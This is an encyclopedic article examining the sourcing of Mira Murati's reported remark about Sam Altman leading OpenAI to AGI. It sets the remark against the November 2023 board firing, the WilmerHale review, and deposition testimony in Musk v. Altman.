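# Mira Murati's reported remark "I don't feel comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI"

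## The people, the board and the firing of November 2023

In 2025 the journalist Karen Hao reported that Mira Murati had said, "I don't feel comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI," referring to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Hao dated the remark to 2023, when Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer. It appeared in Hao's book *Empire of AI* and in an adapted excerpt in The Atlantic on 15 May 2025. Journalists have since mentioned the remark alongside the OpenAI board's decision to fire Altman in November 2023 and its reinstatement of him within a week. For example, *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) quotes part of it just after recounting the firing.

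### OpenAI and its nonprofit board

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Altman, Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever and nine others founded it in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

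In its charter, OpenAI says its "primary fiduciary duty", meaning its first obligation to act in someone else's interest, is to humanity. It also promises that if another project that shares its values and concern for safety comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing and help. Because OpenAI existed to build AGI, the question of who should lead it there mattered more inside the company than the choice of a chief executive does in most firms.

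As a nonprofit, the laboratory could not raise the money its work turned out to need, so in March 2019 it set up a commercial arm, which OpenAI (2019) described as a "capped-profit" company. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board kept control. Investors and employees signed papers accepting that the company's duty to the charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Only a minority of the directors could hold a financial interest in the company, and those who did could not vote on matters where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

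By 2023 Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI and held a minority economic interest in its commercial arm, but it had no seat on the board. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* explains that the directors also had the power to decide when OpenAI had attained AGI, and that this decision would end Microsoft's licences to the company's technology.

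This is why a handful of people, most of whom didn't work at OpenAI, could dismiss the head of one of the most valuable start-ups in the world. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the board, and directors who remove a successful chief executive have to answer to them, whereas OpenAI's directors had a duty to its mission. Altman had presented this as a safeguard. *OpenAI #12*, by the blogger thezvi, lists among the key facts that Altman had repeatedly said in public that the board could fire him and that this was important.

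On 28 October 2025 OpenAI announced that its nonprofit had become the OpenAI Foundation and its commercial arm a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The foundation still controls the company, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, but investors now hold ordinary stock, without the old cap on their returns.

### Who sat on the board, and who did not

The board began 2023 with nine members. Three left during the year, and the others could not agree with Altman on replacements, so six remained in November.

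Three of the six board members were founders who worked at OpenAI. Altman, a former president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, had been chief executive since 2019. Greg Brockman was OpenAI's president and chaired the board. Sutskever was chief scientist and had helped create AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that many in the field regard as the start of the modern AI boom.

The other three, the outside directors, did not work at the company and held no equity in it. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer website Quora. Helen Toner was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington. Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur and an adjunct scientist at the Rand Corporation. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported in its coverage of her evidence in court that she had joined the board in November 2018.

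Murati joined OpenAI in 2018, became chief technology officer in May 2022, and by the autumn of 2023 led its research, product and safety work. She could talk to the directors, but she had no vote because she was not on the board.

OpenAI's bylaws allowed a majority of the directors to remove any one of them by written consent, without prior warning or a formal meeting. The board had six directors, so a majority was four. The three outside directors therefore needed at least one of the founders to join them, and Sutskever did.

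### From the vote to the return

The New York Times published a detailed reconstruction of the events in December 2023, based on interviews with more than 25 people. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser also carries it, under the title *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. Most of its sources are anonymous, but the main dates are undisputed.

On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the outside directors held a 15-minute video call and voted, one by one, to dismiss Altman. They kept the plan secret because they feared he would rally his supporters.

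At about noon in California on Friday 17 November, Altman joined a video call from a Las Vegas hotel, expecting to meet Sutskever alone. All four directors were on the call, and they told him he was fired. In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", that this had hindered the board in its responsibilities, and that the board no longer had confidence in him. The directors named Murati interim chief executive, effective immediately. They also removed Brockman as chair. He was to stay on as president, but he resigned the same day.

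The directors then faced about 15 OpenAI executives, who demanded an explanation and threatened to leave that night unless the board resigned. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. Toner replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". Kwon was thinking of the company itself, while Toner was referring to the purpose for which the nonprofit controlled it under the 2019 structure.

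By Saturday 18 November the directors were talking to Altman about his possible return. Murati joined his supporters at his house that day and told the board that she could no longer serve as interim chief executive. Talks continued through Sunday 19 November, but the two sides could not agree on new directors or on whether a law firm should review Altman's leadership. That evening the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a founder of the video-streaming service Twitch who had argued for developing AI slowly. Shortly before midnight Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI laboratory and invited their colleagues to join them.

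On Monday 20 November, nearly the whole staff warned in a letter to the board that they might leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. More than 700 of the 770 employees had signed by that morning, and the count usually given is 745. Sutskever also signed. He had voted for the firing four days earlier and now wrote that he deeply regretted his part in it.

The parties reached a deal late on Tuesday 21 November. Altman would return as chief executive but would not rejoin the board for the time being, and he accepted an independent investigation. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave the board. D'Angelo would stay, joined by Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Some accounts give 22 November as the date of Altman's return, and Fortune (2023) reported the formal reinstatement on 29 November. In a message to staff that day,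 which OpenAI published, Altman confirmed that Murati would return as chief technology officer.

### What the board explained, and what others supplied

The board's public explanation was little more than that Altman had been "not consistently candid". It did not say what he had concealed, from whom, or when. OpenAI's outside lawyer had advised the directors to limit what they said, and in the meeting with the executives they added only that Altman had lied to the board and that they could not elaborate for legal reasons. When Nadella asked D'Angelo whether Altman had done anything nefarious, D'Angelo answered "No" and spoke in generalities. A second statement, issued on the Sunday, added little to the first. It defended the decision by citing Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency", a phrase that appears in The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith*.

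The day after the firing, Fortune (2023) described the exact reasons as "shrouded in mystery". One explanation that circulated was that the directors had acted to slow down a dangerous technology. A more specific version was that researchers had warned them by letter about Q*, an internal project on mathematical reasoning. Musk, by then a critic of OpenAI, shared a different letter, supposedly from OpenAI staff, that accused Altman and Brockman of deceit. If Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* is right that the board never received either letter, neither can have prompted the firing.

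The New York Times reported more ordinary quarrels. The directors had clashed with Altman over the empty board seats, and they worried that he was not telling them everything about his talks with investors in the Middle East on a venture to make AI chips. In October 2023 Toner published a paper that praised OpenAI's rival Anthropic for holding back a product, and Altman complained to her about it. According to people who knew of the conversations, he then told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. When they asked McCauley, she called this "absolutely false". The episode did much to convince some directors that Altman was playing them against each other. An OpenAI spokesperson said this account differed significantly from Altman's recollection.

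Toner gave the first fuller account from inside the board in May 2024. She said, in remarks reported by Fortune (2024), that after years of such behaviour all four directors who fired Altman had concluded that they could not believe what he told them. Her examples included the release of ChatGPT, his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund, and inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She was a party to the dispute and had lost her seat six months earlier, but her explanation matches the wording of the original announcement. She and McCauley later gave evidence about the decision in Musk v. Altman, Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its leaders, which went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. CBS News reported that the jury heard from both.

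### The WilmerHale review

A committee of Taylor and Summers hired WilmerHale, an American law firm, on 8 December 2023 to conduct the investigation that Altman had accepted. The lawyers held dozens of interviews, including with former directors and OpenAI executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They finished in March 2024.

The summary that OpenAI released attributes the firing to a breakdown of trust between the old board and Altman. WilmerHale concluded that the announcement of 17 November had accurately stated the board's decision and reasons. It also concluded that the directors had not fired him because they were worried about how safe or secure OpenAI's products were, how fast it was developing them, the state of its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners. The firm criticized the directors for acting quickly, without warning key stakeholders, conducting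 a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. It found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

WilmerHale found that the directors had the right to fire Altman but did not have to. It did not find that they had been wrong to distrust him. Its finding on safety also does not plainly contradict Toner's account. A director who believes that the chief executive misinformed her about safety procedures has a complaint about both trust and safety, and it could be summarized as either.

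The new board declared its full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and Altman regained his seat as a director. Taylor told reporters that the matter had been "simply a breakdown in trust" and that the old board had acted in good faith. But both members of the committee that oversaw the investigation had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, and OpenAI published only a summary, not the full report (OODA Loop, 2024). The findings may still be true, but outsiders cannot check them against the evidence or learn what OpenAI's executives told the lawyers about Altman.

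## Where the quotation comes from and how it has been repeated

Murati's remark reached the public through one journalist, Karen Hao. Penguin Press published Hao's book *Empire of AI* five days after the Atlantic excerpt appeared and at least sixteen months after Murati spoke. The excerpt and the book count as a single source for the remark because Hao adapted the excerpt from the book.

How reliable the exact words are depends on how they passed from Murati to Hao, but later writers have tended to leave that out. Some name no listener, and Nolan's report for Fortune describes the listeners only as "staffers".

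### How Hao reported the book

Hao studied at MIT and worked as an engineer in Silicon Valley before becoming a journalist. She visited OpenAI's offices and wrote about the company for MIT Technology Review before ChatGPT existed, and later reported for The Wall Street Journal.

C-VILLE Weekly's *Karen Hao’s new book explores the impact of artificial intelligence* quotes the book's description of its research: over 300 interviews with around 260 people, and "an extensive trove of correspondence and documents". In *Decolonizing the Future*, a podcast interview with Hao, Hendrix said 90 of the interviewees were current or former OpenAI people. Another 40 had worked at Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind or Scale AI.

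Altman criticized the book on social media. OpenAI declined to cooperate with it, so Hao had to rely on documents and on people who talked to her without the company's approval to learn about private conversations there. Few of those people were probably neutral about Altman, since nearly all the staff had signed the letter demanding that the directors resign.

Deck (2025), reviewing the book for The Nation in *The True Threat of OpenAI*, calls its history of the company "meticulous" and describes its argument that OpenAI is building a global force to rival the old colonial powers. A critical thesis can affect which quotations an author selects, though it doesn't make them false. Hao would have had less reason to include a remark by Murati in Altman's favour than this one. In November 2025 Hao acknowledged that a unit error had led the book to overstate a Chilean data centre's water use a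 thousandfold, but that error has no direct bearing on how she reported conversations.

Readers can tell from the number of interviews how widely Hao asked, but not how many people vouched for any particular sentence. A private conversation may have had only two people in it.

### What stands behind a quoted conversation

Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* reproduces another exchange from the Atlantic excerpt that shows how Hao sourced some of her dialogue. In the summer of 2023, Sutskever told a group of new researchers that OpenAI would build a bunker before it released AGI, because governments would want the technology so badly that the scientists would need protection. Hao printed this as dialogue and attributed it to a researcher who was in the room. Two other sources confirmed to her that Sutskever commonly mentioned such a bunker.

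Those two sources support the claim that Sutskever talked about a bunker, but the one researcher is the only source for the words he used at that meeting. Elsewhere in the same passage, Hao names Geoffrey Hinton, Sutskever's doctoral supervisor, as a source for Sutskever's belief that AGI was imminent, but cites unnamed "sources familiar with his thinking" for his loss of faith in Altman.

When Fortune (2025) reported on the excerpt, it attributed Sutskever's bunker remarks to "people present at the time", although the excerpt cited only one witness. A reader of Fortune would therefore think the wording was better supported than it was.

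Readers can't tell from the quotation marks around Murati's sentence whether a journalist heard a recording, read notes made during the conversation, or listened to someone recall it a year later. Notes are better evidence of wording than memory, though they contain only what the note-taker thought worth writing down. People who rely on memory usually remember the gist but lose some of the phrasing. If the account came from someone who had only heard about the conversation, the words also passed through a second person's memory.

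Small changes of phrasing would matter here. "I don't feel comfortable" expresses unease, and a person can feel uneasy about a chief executive while still wanting him to stay. "I don't trust Sam to lead us to AGI" would be a harsher judgement, yet a listener might remember either sentence as the other. A somewhat imprecise quotation can still support the claim that Murati had doubts about Altman in this role, but an argument that depends on the word "comfortable" needs evidence that someone recorded that word. A careful citation should therefore include whatever Hao says about how she obtained the line.

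### Sutskever's remark about the button

Writers often pair Murati's line with one from Sutskever. According to Slashdot's summary of the Atlantic excerpt, Sutskever told three board members shortly before the firing that he did not think Altman was "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI". The three were almost certainly the outside directors, whose votes he needed to remove Altman.

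A similar version appears in a published summary of *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI* (Farrow and Marantz, 2026), a separate New Yorker investigation of the firing. According to the summary, Sutskever told a single board member that Altman was not "the guy who should have his finger on the button". The listener is different in this version, "the finger" is "his finger", and "for AGI" is missing. Sutskever may have used the image more than once, two people may have remembered one remark differently, or the summary may have shortened it. Both versions agree on what he meant, so the substance of the remark is more certain than its exact wording.

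Sutskever also put related doubts in writing in autumn 2023, when he compiled about seventy pages of Slack messages, personnel documents and commentary for other directors. According to the account on Readwise, he expressed concern in one of his memos about entrusting the technology to someone who "just tells people what they want to hear". The phrase about the button fits what he was writing at the time, though this doesn't prove that he used it.

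The publications that repeat Murati's remark add no independent support for it. *The OpenAI Files*, a collection of criticisms of the company, and Nolan's report both take her words from The Atlantic. Keach Hagey's *The Optimist*, a book about Altman and OpenAI published at around the same time as Hao's, relied mostly on the same sources as Hao's book, so a match between the two accounts may only show that the people interviewed told the story consistently.

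The pairing also makes the two remarks look more alike than they are. Sutskever gave a verdict on Altman's fitness to control AGI to people who could act on it. Murati, as quoted, described her own discomfort with Altman leading the company towards AGI. Neither remark includes a call to dismiss him. Sutskever's vote on 16 November shows how far he was prepared to act on his view, but Murati had no vote.

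### The OpenAI Files

*The OpenAI Files* (2025) appeared on 18 June, about a month after the excerpt. Two nonprofit watchdogs, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, compiled the website, which documents concerns about OpenAI's governance, leadership and culture. They were campaigning for changes at the company while it planned its restructuring. They said they had taken no funding or editorial direction from OpenAI's competitors, including Anthropic and Musk's xAI.

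The compilers placed Murati's remark under the heading "Voices from Inside OpenAI". The entry includes her name, a job title, the words "Departed late 2024", the full sentence in quotation marks, the date 15 May 2025 and a link to The Atlantic. It omits whom she was speaking to, the occasion, and how Hao learned of the remark.

Hao dated the remark to 2023, when Murati was still OpenAI's chief technology officer and almost a year from leaving. But the only full date in the entry is the day The Atlantic published the excerpt, and it appears beside a note that Murati had left the company. Someone who reads only the entry could easily think she said this in 2025, as a former executive, or that it was her reason for leaving.

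The layout also presents different kinds of evidence in the same way. Next to Murati's entry is one for Jan Leike, OpenAI's former head of alignment (the work of making AI systems act as people intend). Leike himself wrote on X that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and anyone can check the wording against his post. Murati's sentence came from a journalist's account of something she had said in 2023. A reader has to follow the links to discover this difference.

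### Fortune's "told staffers"

Two days later, Nolan reported on *The OpenAI Files* for Fortune and noted that much of its content had already appeared in the press. Nolan credited the quotation to Hao's Atlantic article and wrote that in 2023 Murati "told staffers" she was not "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI". OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

Nolan restored the year, which *The OpenAI Files* had left out, and turned the first half of the sentence into reported speech without changing its meaning. The word "staffers", however, does not come from *The OpenAI Files*, whose entry names no audience. It changes the story considerably, because it suggests that Murati, as chief technology officer, shared her doubts about the chief executive with a group of employees, or in several conversations, and that most of those people worked under her. Telling one colleague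 in confidence would have been sharing a private worry, while telling a director would have meant informing someone with the power to remove Altman. Murati has denied that she approached the board about him.

After reporting that Murati "told staffers" her concern, Nolan writes in the same sentence that Sutskever "said" his line about the button, but names no audience for him. Readers will naturally assume that he was also speaking to employees. In the Atlantic excerpt, Sutskever was speaking to three board members in the weeks when they were deciding whether to fire Altman. Nolan quotes him accurately, but leaving out the listeners makes an approach to the directors seem like a complaint to employees.

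A writer who cites Murati's remark can avoid the problem by leaving out "staffers" and saying only that, according to Hao, Murati said it in 2023. A writer who wants to name the audience should take it from Hao's text rather than from Fortune.

Nolan's article also shows how the remark became linked to the firing. It describes Altman's removal and the concerns people gave as the reason at the time, then adds that, according to later reports, several executives including Murati and Sutskever had "raised questions about Altman's suitability for the role". The two quotations follow. Nolan does not claim that Murati's remark led the board to act, but the order of the paragraphs suggests it. That conclusion is sound for Sutskever, who spoke to the directors and then voted with them, but for Murati it would require evidence that her doubts reached the board, which the quotation does not provide.

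## What Murati objected to in Altman's management

Murati's remark, as Hao printed it, gives no reason for her discomfort. The best evidence of what bothered her about Altman is her deposition in Musk v. Altman, which is sworn testimony recorded on video before the trial. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) dates the main figures' depositions, including Murati's, to 2025. The jury in Oakland watched hers on 6 May 2026.

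### What she said under oath

Murati's main complaint was that Altman was inconsistent. According to Bensinger and Babu (2026) of Reuters, she was concerned about him "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She said he was "creating chaos" and had at times deceived her and others. Business Insider's account, reproduced in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, adds that he had trouble "making decisions on big controversial things" and tended to tell people what they wanted to hear.

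Lawyers also asked Murati about harsher descriptions of Altman. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026) reports that when they asked about his candour, truthfulness and honesty towards her by the autumn of 2023, she replied, "Not always." She answered yes when asked whether he had undermined her as chief technology officer and whether he had pitted other executives against one another. The lawyers' wording closely follows the memo that Sutskever sent to the outside directors. Murati's agreement under oath is significant evidence, but it would be inaccurate to quote the description as her own phrase.

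Reporters quoted Murati differently, even though they had a recording to work from. Business Insider's version says Altman told the second person "a completely different thing" rather than the opposite. Two opposite statements can't both be true, but a chief executive who tells an engineer and a salesperson different things may only be choosing what concerns each of them. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that Murati described Musk as "creating chaos", almost certainly a mistake for Altman, whom the other reports name.

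Murati testified that her criticism was "completely management related", as Peters (2026) reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*. She had a very hard job in a complex organization, and she wanted Altman to "lead with clarity" and "not undermine my ability to do my job". She was asking him to lead better rather than asking for another leader, since people usually make such requests of a boss they expect to keep working for.

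### The review of GPT-4 Turbo

Murati's one detailed example concerned a safety procedure. OpenAI and Microsoft's joint Deployment Safety Board reviewed powerful models before release. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need the board's review.

She then checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021. She testified that Kwon's account and Altman's were "not the same thing". As a precaution, she sent the model through the review. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman's statement to her had been truthful, she answered, "No."

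Peters does not name the model. Farrow and Marantz, in their New Yorker investigation, identify it as GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI was preparing to release in 2023, and cite the Sutskever memo for the episode. They also quote Kwon's reply when Murati asked him about it on Slack: "ugh . . . confused where sam got that impression". This message is the strongest evidence for her account because Kwon wrote it at the time, when he was not anticipating a lawsuit.

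McCauley's deposition supports identifying the model as GPT-4 Turbo. A lawyer asked whether the directors' reasons for firing Altman had included his "misrepresentation" that the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from review. McCauley said yes and added that the directors had seen screenshots, as Heath reports. Her answer is good evidence that the episode influenced the board, but she didn't hear Altman's conversation with Murati, so she can't independently confirm what he said.

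Peters writes that Altman "lied" to Murati. In the testimony he quotes, she was more restrained, calling the difference between the two men's accounts a "misalignment", meaning that they did not match. Her "No" answered a question about whether the statement was true, and a false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false. Kwon's word "impression" leaves open the possibility that Altman had misunderstood something a lawyer told him.

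An earlier incident makes an innocent mistake somewhat less likely. In December 2022, according to Farrow and Marantz, Altman assured the directors that a safety panel had approved various features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and learned that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones. Both times, Altman described a safety check as complete or unnecessary when it was neither, and both errors would have made a release easier. Two cases are too few to prove intent, but they help explain why a colleague would start checking what he told her.

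An OpenAI representative told The New Yorker that the GPT-4 Turbo matter was "not a big deal", playing down its importance without disputing Murati's facts. That response has some merit, since the committee did review the model, but it did so because Murati had checked with Kwon instead of taking Altman's word.

### What she told Altman directly

Murati had been complaining to Altman himself for at least a year before the firing. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a trial exhibit listing her complaints about his management, which she apparently gave to him. The list is dated 30 September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

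Murati wrote that "constant panic" about projects, people and goals "generates chaos and churn". The company talked about focus, but in practice it tried to do everything quickly, because pressure kept forcing it to change priorities and move people around. She also objected to hearing about Altman's concerns from other people, which she said undermined the company's leadership. Altman often told her that an area or person was failing while also saying that he didn't know what was going on and might be wrong, and these messages seemed to conflict.

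Murati also complained about money, writing that the goal people at OpenAI cited most was $100 million in revenue and that in Altman's view "it didn't matter how we got to this number". The figure probably came from outside OpenAI, since Musk's lawyers said in a filing that Microsoft had told Altman OpenAI needed $100 million in revenue to secure its next $10 billion investment. If they were right, some of the pressure on OpenAI that Murati attributed to Altman's style came from Microsoft, its main investor.

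Murati told Altman to "get informed", to use official channels when he wanted to change something, and to come directly to her when he was unsure how work was going. She offered to set up in-depth reviews until he felt he understood the situation. The quoted parts of the document contain nothing about whether he was fit to run OpenAI.

Murati's complaint about haste and shifting priorities predates the trial. She was already writing about "chaos" in September 2022, when she was one of Altman's senior executives. In a group text exchange from the same year, which Heath reproduces, she objected to rushing out a release "at any cost" because a rival, Stability AI, was about to publish a similar model. These dates matter for judging her testimony because she had left OpenAI by the time lawyers questioned her and went on to found a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab, which could have given her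 a business reason to speak badly of Altman.

Press accounts also describe a memo that Murati sent Altman closer to the firing. Fortune (2024), citing The New York Times, reports that the board "in part seized upon" her criticism to remove him. Gizmodo's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* cites The New Yorker as reporting that Murati sent memos to Altman and the board soon after the GPT-4 Turbo episode. Farrow and Marantz, however, attribute the autumn 2023 memos to Sutskever and say that Murati gave him material. The September 2022 list is a safer source for her direct feedback because its date and some of its text are public.

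Any effect the feedback had did not last. The GPT-4 Turbo episode took place in the year after she wrote the list. Gizmodo also cites a Forbes report that Murati testified Altman kept delaying important decisions and giving colleagues inconsistent messages after he returned to OpenAI.

### How Altman has answered

Altman testified on 12 May 2026, six days after the jury watched Murati's deposition. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers used her testimony, along with Sutskever's and Toner's, to attack his credibility in cross-examination. Steven Molo, one of the lawyers, began by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman said. When Molo suggested that people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman replied, "I have heard people say that."

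Molo then asked whether Altman had misled people in business. Altman answered that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". The German broadcaster DW reports that Molo told him this did not answer the question and asked it again. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’ in trial* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Altman said he disagreed with the testimony that had depicted him as dishonest.

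These replies reject the general charge. Neither Ortutay and O'Brien nor Bloomberg reports Altman answering the specific complaints about what he told Murati regarding the legal department or those in her 2022 list. When The Verge asked him why the board had lost trust in him, he said that would be "a better question for them".

Altman gave his fullest response about his management style in the New Yorker investigation, where he attributed criticism of his honesty to having been "too much of a conflict avoider", especially early in his career. This would explain part of what Murati described, since someone who dislikes confrontation may agree with two colleagues who want incompatible things without planning to deceive either. It explains the GPT-4 Turbo episode less well, because telling Murati that the model needed review was unlikely to start a quarrel.

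The verdict does not settle whose account was right. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reported the outcome on 19 May, but the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission. Jurors could have believed all of Murati's testimony and still found against Musk.

### Poor management and fitness to lead OpenAI to AGI

Murati's testimony supports the claim that Altman managed badly and that his senior staff could not always rely on what he told them. Kwon's message and the 2022 list back up her testimony, and Sutskever wrote something similar. The further claim that Altman should not lead OpenAI to AGI also requires some reason to think that these faults disqualify a person from that task, and that OpenAI would do better under someone else.

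Sutskever linked Altman's conduct to AGI safety. He concluded that it "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI", according to Farrow and Marantz. Murati does not make this argument in the published reports of her testimony. According to Business Insider, she testified that the "chaos" Altman created troubled her, not safety. She also said she had wanted him to remain chief executive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among* (2026), but the reason she gave was that OpenAI might fall apart, which does not imply that she trusted his judgement about AGI.

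Her conduct in another dispute fits this testimony. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control AI far more capable than people. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, complained to Murati that the company was not keeping this promise. Farrow and Marantz report that she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If her main quarrel with Altman had been over safety, she would have had good reason to take Leike's side.

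On the other hand, management and safety are hard to separate at a company trying to build AGI. A chief executive who gives his technology chief wrong information about whether a model needs a safety review has both managed badly and weakened a safeguard. Murati may have felt in 2023 that Altman was the wrong person to lead the company to AGI because she had to check his statements, and later described the same experience to lawyers as a management problem. She had publicly supported Altman's return, which gave her a reason to keep her criticism narrow. Her testimony makes Hao's report of the remark believable but doesn't confirm it.

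Murati mentions AGI once in the messages Field quotes. During the night of 19 November 2023, she texted Altman that the directors did not care if everyone quit and just did not want his "hand on agi". She was passing on the board's position, and it is unclear from the message whether she shared it.

It is also unclear whether anyone has asked Murati under oath about the sentence in Hao's book. Peters, Field, Dupré, Reuters and Business Insider don't mention such a question, but the court had unsealed only parts of the depositions when Heath wrote about them. Heath dates the depositions only to 2025, so the lawyers may have questioned Murati before The Atlantic published the remark that May. Her testimony can't be cited as an admission or a denial that she said it.

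## Whether Murati took her concerns to the board and supported the firing

More than a year before Hao published the remark, Murati denied going to the board about Altman. She was responding to a New York Times report of 7 March 2024 that she had played a pivotal role in his firing. Her denial was narrower than many later summaries suggest, and most of the evidence since then concerns claims she did not deny.

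### The New York Times report and her reply

In the passages that thezvi quotes, the Times cites anonymous sources who said that Murati "approached some members of the board" in October 2023 with concerns about Altman's leadership. She described a pattern in which he charmed people into supporting him and then undermined those who resisted or took too long to decide. She also told the directors about a private memo she had sent him and shared some of its contents. Sutskever brought directors similar complaints at about the same time, and some of them began to fear that both executives would leave if Altman's behaviour continued.

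Isaac (2024), one of the newspaper's reporters, announced the story on X, writing that Murati had "approached the board". This is less precise than the article's wording, "some members". Altman and Brockman were both directors, so she could hardly have raised the matter with the whole board in confidence. At 5.50 that evening, California time, Isaac added that Murati had just replied in a note on OpenAI's internal Slack.

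In the note, which thezvi reproduces, Murati wrote that she "never reached out to the board to give feedback about Sam". She said that when individual directors contacted her directly, she answered with "all feedback Sam already knew". She wrote that this did not mean she was "responsible for or supported the old board's actions", which she said she had fought "aggressively" and still found "perplexing". The next day she posted the note on X and accused the former board of trying to "scapegoat" her through anonymous claims.

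By her own account, Murati criticized Altman to directors before they fired him, but she denied starting those conversations or supporting what the directors did afterwards. Some coverage missed this distinction. The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati says she was not involved* (2024) correctly reports that she gave the board feedback when asked, but its headline overstates her denial. When she left OpenAI that September, Fortune (2024) wrote that the Times had reported her complaining to the board about Altman's management, "though she denied this", but she had denied only making the first approach.

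thezvi argued at the time that both accounts could be technically true. It isn't hard to imagine how. A director asks the chief technology officer how things are going and gets a long, troubling answer about the chief executive. The director may later remember that she raised concerns, while she remembers that she answered a question. Sutskever's position makes the line harder still to draw, because he was a director as well as a fellow executive. Anything Murati told him about Altman reached a member of the board, even if she thought she was talking to a colleague.

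Murati's denial alone doesn't settle the matter, since later testimony conflicts with another denial from that week. According to Gwern, a pseudonymous writer quoted by thezvi, Sutskever's lawyer said on the record that Sutskever had not approached the board about Altman. But Toner later testified that one starting point for the firing was Sutskever reaching out to confide his concerns, Ortutay and O'Brien report. The published accounts of Toner's testimony include no comparable statement about Murati. Toner described conversations between Murati and the directors, but the accounts don't identify who started them.

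Hao's version, at least as others have retold it, also leaves unclear whether Murati or the directors made the first approach. 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese business magazine's article on *Empire of AI*, describes Murati as reporting problems with Altman's management to the board. That is compatible with her denial if the directors came to her first.

Whether the remark about AGI is also compatible with her denial depends on who heard her say it. If she said it to a colleague who was not a director, it doesn't conflict with the denial, which was only about feedback to the board. If a director asked for her opinion and she answered with this remark, she could still truthfully say that she had not reached out. But it would be hard to accept that Altman already knew all her feedback, unless she had also told him that she was uncomfortable with him leading OpenAI to AGI.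 Nothing in the published parts of her 2022 list of complaints comes close to that. If she sought out a director to say it, her denial was false.

### The material behind the Sutskever memo

In March 2025 Keach Hagey gave a fuller account in The Wall Street Journal, ahead of her book *The Optimist*. According to thezvi's summary, Murati "came to the board" with a list of complaints. One was that Brockman, who reported to Murati, went around her to Altman whenever they disagreed. Altman responded to her criticism by bringing the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings, until she told him she would not share her feedback with the board.

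If that is right, Murati had given Altman an assurance, and speaking to directors afterwards would have broken it, whoever began the conversation. It would also explain why she was so careful in 2024 to say that the directors had come to her. But the order of events is unclear from the summary, and "came to" may be thezvi's phrase rather than Hagey's. In a passage from the book quoted by the blogger Reece (2025), Hagey writes that Murati had given the board "some of the most detailed evidence of Altman's management failings", without saying who approached whom.

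Much of that evidence seems to have come through Sutskever. According to thezvi's summary of Hagey, he collected dozens of examples of alleged lies and other bad behaviour by Altman, most of them supported by screenshots from Murati's Slack. Field reports that by some accounts Murati more or less started the internal discussion about Altman. She is said to have passed Sutskever screenshots, records of text messages and allegations of mismanagement from Altman's time at Y Combinator. The Y Combinator allegations are surprising, because they had nothing to do with whether Altman was making her job harder.

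Farrow and Marantz report that Sutskever compiled his material at the request of fellow directors, with help from like-minded colleagues. Some of the images were taken with a phone, apparently to avoid detection on company devices, and he sent the final memos as disappearing messages. A director who received them recalled that Sutskever was "terrified". The directors' request supports Murati's claim that the board was looking for information, and the precautions show that the people involved understood the risk of gathering it. The published accounts do not establish whether Murati knew what Sutskever would do with what she gave him.

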